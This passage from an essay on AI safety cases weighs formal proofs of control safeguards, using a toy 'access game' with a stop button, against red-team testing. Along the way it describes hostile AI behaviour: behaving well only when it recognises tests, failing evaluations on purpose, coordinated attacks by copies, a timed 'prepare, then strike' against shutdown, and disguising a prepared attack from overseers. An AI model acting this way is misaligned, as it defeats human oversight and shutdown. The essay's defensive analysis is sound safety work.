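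With a hidden variable like this, the 40 failed tests from the Gemini record would be much weaker evidence, showing only that r is at most 8.8 per cent. A campaign of four attempts could then succeed 8.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.006 per cent if the attempts were independent. No campaign long enough to finish the task would meet the 1 per cent limit.

### Why a planned attack is not a random fault

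An AI's decision to attack could act as this kind of hidden variable. When random faults occur independently at each step, a long chain of faults that all serve the same goal is extremely unlikely, but an AI that has decided to attack will pursue the same goal at every step. Similarly, copies of an AI that all attack on the same signal would fail together much more often than copies with independent faults.

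A hostile AI that recognises tests could behave well through 3 million of them. The bound of one in a million would be correct for its behaviour in those runs but would not apply to deployment, and more test runs would lower the bound without changing that.

More efficient sampling does not solve this problem either. Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues estimate how often a model fails on a fixed input, where only the model's choice of tokens is random. If an AI always attacks on one rare input and never on others, like the AI that misbehaved on a single 20-bit pattern, their methods would correctly estimate a failure rate of zero on almost any input evaluators chose.

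The altered copy used in importance sampling provides some evidence about a hostile AI. If the copy causes harm in 10 per cent of runs despite the safeguard, the maximum probability of harm over all policies is at least 10 per cent. A red team that found the same attack would establish the same lower bound. For an untrusted AI, this bound matters more than the reweighted estimate for the original AI, which might still be one in a million.

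If an AI fails test runs on purpose, its lack of successes puts no upper bound on what it could do. Evaluators can instead have a red team's policy attempt each milestone, but the transport assumption then requires that the deployed AI is never more likely to pass a milestone than that policy was, even after the AI has spent weeks learning from its own failures.

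## Combining proofs and evaluations in one safety argument

Even with a proof, harm can still occur within the small risk that the proof allows, or because one of the proof's assumptions is false. If A means that every assumption holds in the deployment, then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, given A) + P(not A).

Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if its assumptions hold, and analysts see a 1 per cent chance that some assumption is false. These probabilities add up to 1.0001 per cent, so the proof supports a claim that the chance of harm is at most about 1 per cent. Halving the chance of a false assumption would cut this total nearly in half, whereas improving the proof's limit to one in a billion would barely change it.

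*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) makes this point in discussing the risk of a disaster at particle colliders such as the Large Hadron Collider. If an argument puts a risk far below the chance that the argument is flawed, its figure is a poor guide to the actual risk. The paper looks for flaws in an argument's theory, model and calculation, and arguments based on game models can have flaws in all three. The rules for asynchronous games that counted losing strategies as winning were a flaw in theory. Leaving "disable the check" out of a table is a flaw in the model, and a solver that wrongly reports "unsatisfiable" makes an error in calculation.

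If people rely on the same proof for 1,000 deployments, the risk that the proof allows could reach a total of 0.1 per cent. The doubt stays at 1 per cent if it concerns a fixed fact, such as whether the model leaves out a move, because the model is then wrong in every deployment or in none. If it is wrong, all 1,000 deployments are exposed at once.

The bound treats harm as certain once an assumption fails. Evaluators can sometimes tighten it by breaking an assumption on purpose. If they switch off the checking tool and the rest of the safeguard still stops four-fifths of the red team's attacks, a 1 per cent chance that the tool fails adds 0.2 per cent to the bound instead of 1 per cent. The lower figure is valid only if the deployed AI is no better at attacking than the red team.

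### Putting a number on the doubt

Nobody can measure the 1 per cent directly, because there is no large sample of similar deployments in which to count false assumptions. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticises AI companies' safety frameworks for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. An invented figure for doubt about the assumptions would deserve the same criticism.

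But leaving the term out sets it to zero, which nobody has measured either and which is much less plausible. A range may be enough for a decision. If the doubt is between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the bound is too, and one in a million is the wrong figure to quote. An organisation can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. To claim 0.1 per cent, its analysts would have to be wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 judgements of this kind, and few people have a record that could support that confidence.

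Past proofs give a rough check on these judgements. Fonseca and colleagues found flaws in all three verified systems they examined. Three research prototypes are a tiny sample, and not every flaw would lead to a catastrophe, but the result makes 1 per cent look optimistic for a new proof whose assumptions nobody has tested.

Analysts can judge the doubt more easily if they split it by assumption. The chance that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum of each assumption's chance of failing, even if the assumptions tend to fail together. Five assumptions that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing therefore contribute at most 5 per cent doubt.

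*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bound to combine three layers of safeguards for AI agents. Each layer's contract guarantees some property with a stated probability if an assumption holds, and the next layer takes that property as its own assumption. In the paper's example, a caregiver sends a robot to check on people in several rooms. One layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the rules, another decides whether the robot may act in the current conditions, and the last controls its movements.

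If each of the three layers works with probability 0.99, their failure chances add up to 0.03, so all three work at least 97 per cent of the time. At 0.6 each, the failure chances add up to more than 1, so the bound gives no information. These probabilities describe a whole population of inputs, but an untrusted AI could seek out the inputs on which a layer fails. A contract meant to hold against it would therefore need that layer's worst-case rate.

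### How tests correct a model

When the red team does something the table does not include, the analyst can add it as a new AI move and run the model checker again. Runs in which every attack fails can also expose gaps. Evaluators can translate each step in their logs into the model's states and moves, and any step the table does not allow shows that the model is wrong, even if the step caused no harm. An evaluation with 200 runs of 30 steps provides 6,000 chances to find such a mismatch. Evaluators can also use these runs to estimate catch rates and human error rates for a probabilistic model.

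Testers can also attack one assumption at a time, which is easier than carrying out a complete attack. For instance, a red team can refute the assumption that two agents are isolated by getting a message from one to the other, without finding a harmful use for the message.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such tests for the systems where the company trains its models. OpenAI has groups of its most capable models attempt to get online, break through security barriers or contact other agents that should be out of their reach. Any success would refute a specific assumption about containment, but failures are weaker evidence because the AI attackers may hold back.

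### How a model directs testing

If the model checker returns a negative verdict, its saved replies give the red team a plan to try in the real system, including what to do after each human response. A red team working by trial and error might abandon such a plan early if the first steps have no visible effect.

A positive verdict shows which facts most need testing. In version 2 of the access game, people win by waiting in *access* and stopping in *prepared*. This strategy uses only four of the table's eight cells, those in the "wait" row of *access* and the "stop" row of *prepared*. If any of these four contained *harm*, people could not combine safety with use. The other four could all contain *harm* without affecting the guarantee, so testers can leave them until last, as long as people reliably follow the strategy. If people sometimes wait in *prepared* by mistake, the "wait" row there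 also matters.

Comparing the test logs with the table also shows which situations are untested. The cell in which people stop and the AI strikes in the same round may never come up in ordinary test runs, because the timing has to be exact. Testers can instead start a run from the *prepared* state. Testing every cell covers only the situations in the model, but without a model the evaluators would have no list of situations to check.

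Proofs about software can rule out whole classes of attack. If Moon and Varshney's method shows that an agent framework refuses every request for a file outside one folder, a red team learns little by sending thousands of such requests. It should look for effects that bypass the framework, or for harm that the agent can do with permitted files. The red team should still try a few of the forbidden requests, since a single success would show that something the proof relies on is wrong.

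### One cycle with the access game

If an analyst is unsure whether people can stop the AI once it has an attack ready, the cautious choice is version 1, in which it is too late by then. The model checker finds that people cannot both use the AI and stay safe, and returns the attack "prepare, then strike".

Testers then build a copy of the system with a harmless action in place of the strike. The red team's policy prepares and strikes while people press "stop". If the strike succeeds, the attack is real and the organisation has to change the safeguard, for example by delaying each of the AI's outgoing actions long enough for a stop command to cancel it.

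If the strike never gets through, the testers need to find out why. They may discover that the system already holds outgoing actions in a queue and that stopping clears the queue. The analyst can then correct the model instead of the safeguard. But 300 unexplained failures would not justify that correction, because a faster attacker might still succeed.

Either repair changes the same table cell from *harm* to *off*, which gives version 2. Model checking now shows that people can combine safety with use, provided they can recognise *prepared*. The next step is to test whether the red team can make *prepared* look like *access* on people's screens. If it can, people will have to use a fallback plan, such as waiting once and then stopping.

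Computer scientists use an automated form of this cycle for ordinary hardware and software. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced it in 2000 in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*:

1. Build a small model that allows everything the full system can do, and possibly more.
2. Check the property on the small model. If it holds, it also holds for the full system, so stop.
3. If it fails, test whether the full system can reproduce the counterexample. If it can, report a real error.
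4. If it cannot, add enough detail to the small model to exclude the false alarm, and return to step 2.

The full system in this method is a formal description, such as a program or a circuit design. A computer can therefore prove that a counterexample is a false alarm, and a positive verdict ends the process. The access game, however, has to match real machines and people, which have no complete description. An attack that fails in tests may still be possible, and a positive verdict may only mean that the model omits a move that is possible in reality. Neither result ends the cycle, so people have to decide when the remaining doubt is small enough to stop.

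### Holding both kinds of evidence in a safety case

Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual structure. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test results that support the claim, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. The paper lists both formal methods and empirical results as types of evidence.

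A safety case for the access game might claim that the chance of harm during a stated period of use is at most 5 per cent. One subclaim would be that people have a winning strategy in version 2, with the model checker's output as evidence. The other would be that version 2 includes every option the AI really has and gives people no options they really lack, which depends on tests of each assumption.

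| Assumption | Test that could refute it | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has no moves outside the table | Search for other effects, and compare every log with the table | The proof does not cover the deployment. Suspend access, add the move and check again |
| "Stop" takes effect before a strike | Run timed trials on a heavily loaded system | Version 1 applies, so people must give up use or change the safeguard |
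| People can recognise *prepared* | Ask them to classify screens that the red team has chosen | Only strategies that work without this information remain |
| People follow the strategy | Run unannounced drills, including late in a shift | Add an error rate to the model and compute the worst-case chance of harm |
| The label *harm* covers all the damage that matters | Have outsiders look for damage in runs labelled safe | Change the label and repeat both the proof and the tests |

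Suppose analysts assign a doubt of 3 per cent to the first assumption and 0.5 per cent to each of the other four, for a total of 5 per cent. Removing all doubt about those four would still leave 3 per cent. The first assumption is also the hardest to settle by testing, because its failure would involve something nobody has thought of. An organisation may therefore gain more from a simpler system, in which the AI has fewer ways to act, than from further tests of a complicated one.

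Updating the AI affects each kind of evidence differently. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models owned by other companies, which may update them without notice. The proof about the access game does not depend on which AI is playing, so it still holds after an update as long as the table covers the new AI's options. The timing trials may no longer apply, because the new AI could act faster. Red-team results also need review, since the earlier attackers may be less capable than the new AI.

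AI developers have only recently begun to use safety cases for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI would like this documentation to meet the standard of a safety case but calls that an "aspirational north star". It says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

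OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends repeatedly red-teaming its sandboxes and every service a model could touch during training, and keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. The guidelines do not cover deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior reviewers could each veto a training run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

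The automatic pause is an example of how a safety argument could combine proof and testing. Engineers could try to prove that the run pauses if an alert stays unacknowledged past the deadline, because this is a precise rule about ordinary software. They would need to test whether the monitor raises an alert when a model misbehaves.

By November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage of development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the September guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the AI abandons it. This rule would also help analysts, because a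 failed attempt can reveal a move missing from their model.

### Whether to require guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme to make formal guarantees the standard for powerful AI. It has three components: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. In the access game, these correspond to the table, the formula and the model checker. The programme does not require certainty, because the guarantee may be a bound on a probability.

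Supporters can point out that tests find only the failures somebody looks for. Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the ways an AI agent might fail, so empirical evaluation alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical uses need. This argument is strongest for irreversible harm. A Semafor columnist writes in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that safety evaluations rely on knowledge from past mistakes. He adds that, on the view that AI could permanently escape human control, it would be the first technology too dangerous to learn about through mistakes.

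The same columnist doubts that anyone can truly certify an AI model as safe. Research on AI agents partly supports this doubt. According to Dantas and colleagues, no current system gives a formally grounded guarantee for an agent's whole task, and no method combines sound verdicts, complete coverage, large scale, accurate specifications and useful results. A rule that demanded such a guarantee today would in effect prohibit many agents. People who consider the risk extreme might accept that result. A weaker rule that accepted any proof could reward developers for proving something easy and calling the system safe.

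The main alternative is to combine several imperfect safeguards and test them continually. OpenAI takes this approach. In July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the right choices can make risks very small but never exactly zero. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers the industry's best practices badly inadequate for what is coming.

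Much of this disagreement concerns systems for which neither side has enough evidence yet. Layered safeguards work well only if the layers don't fail together, and a capable AI might find a weakness they share. It may also have options that nobody has listed, while a guarantee needs a world model that includes the AI's real options. Either way, the people making the safety claim would have to justify a low estimate of the probability that they have missed something.

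Rules could require developers to prove properties of the software that controls permissions, isolation and automatic pauses, because precise specifications are possible there. For human judgement and AI monitors, the rules could require developers to report test results and estimate the remaining uncertainty. This would demand less than the guaranteed safe AI programme but more than a list of safeguards.

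OpenAI's later proposal allows for either approach. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show sufficient safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The proposal does not settle how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

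Outside reviewers would also need evidence they can check themselves. They can rerun a model checker on a published game model with little effort, although they still have to judge whether the game model matches the deployment. To confirm a red team's results, they need access to the safeguard and to attackers of similar skill. The capability limits in OpenAI's proposal would also be hard to check. They would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published perplexity values come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.
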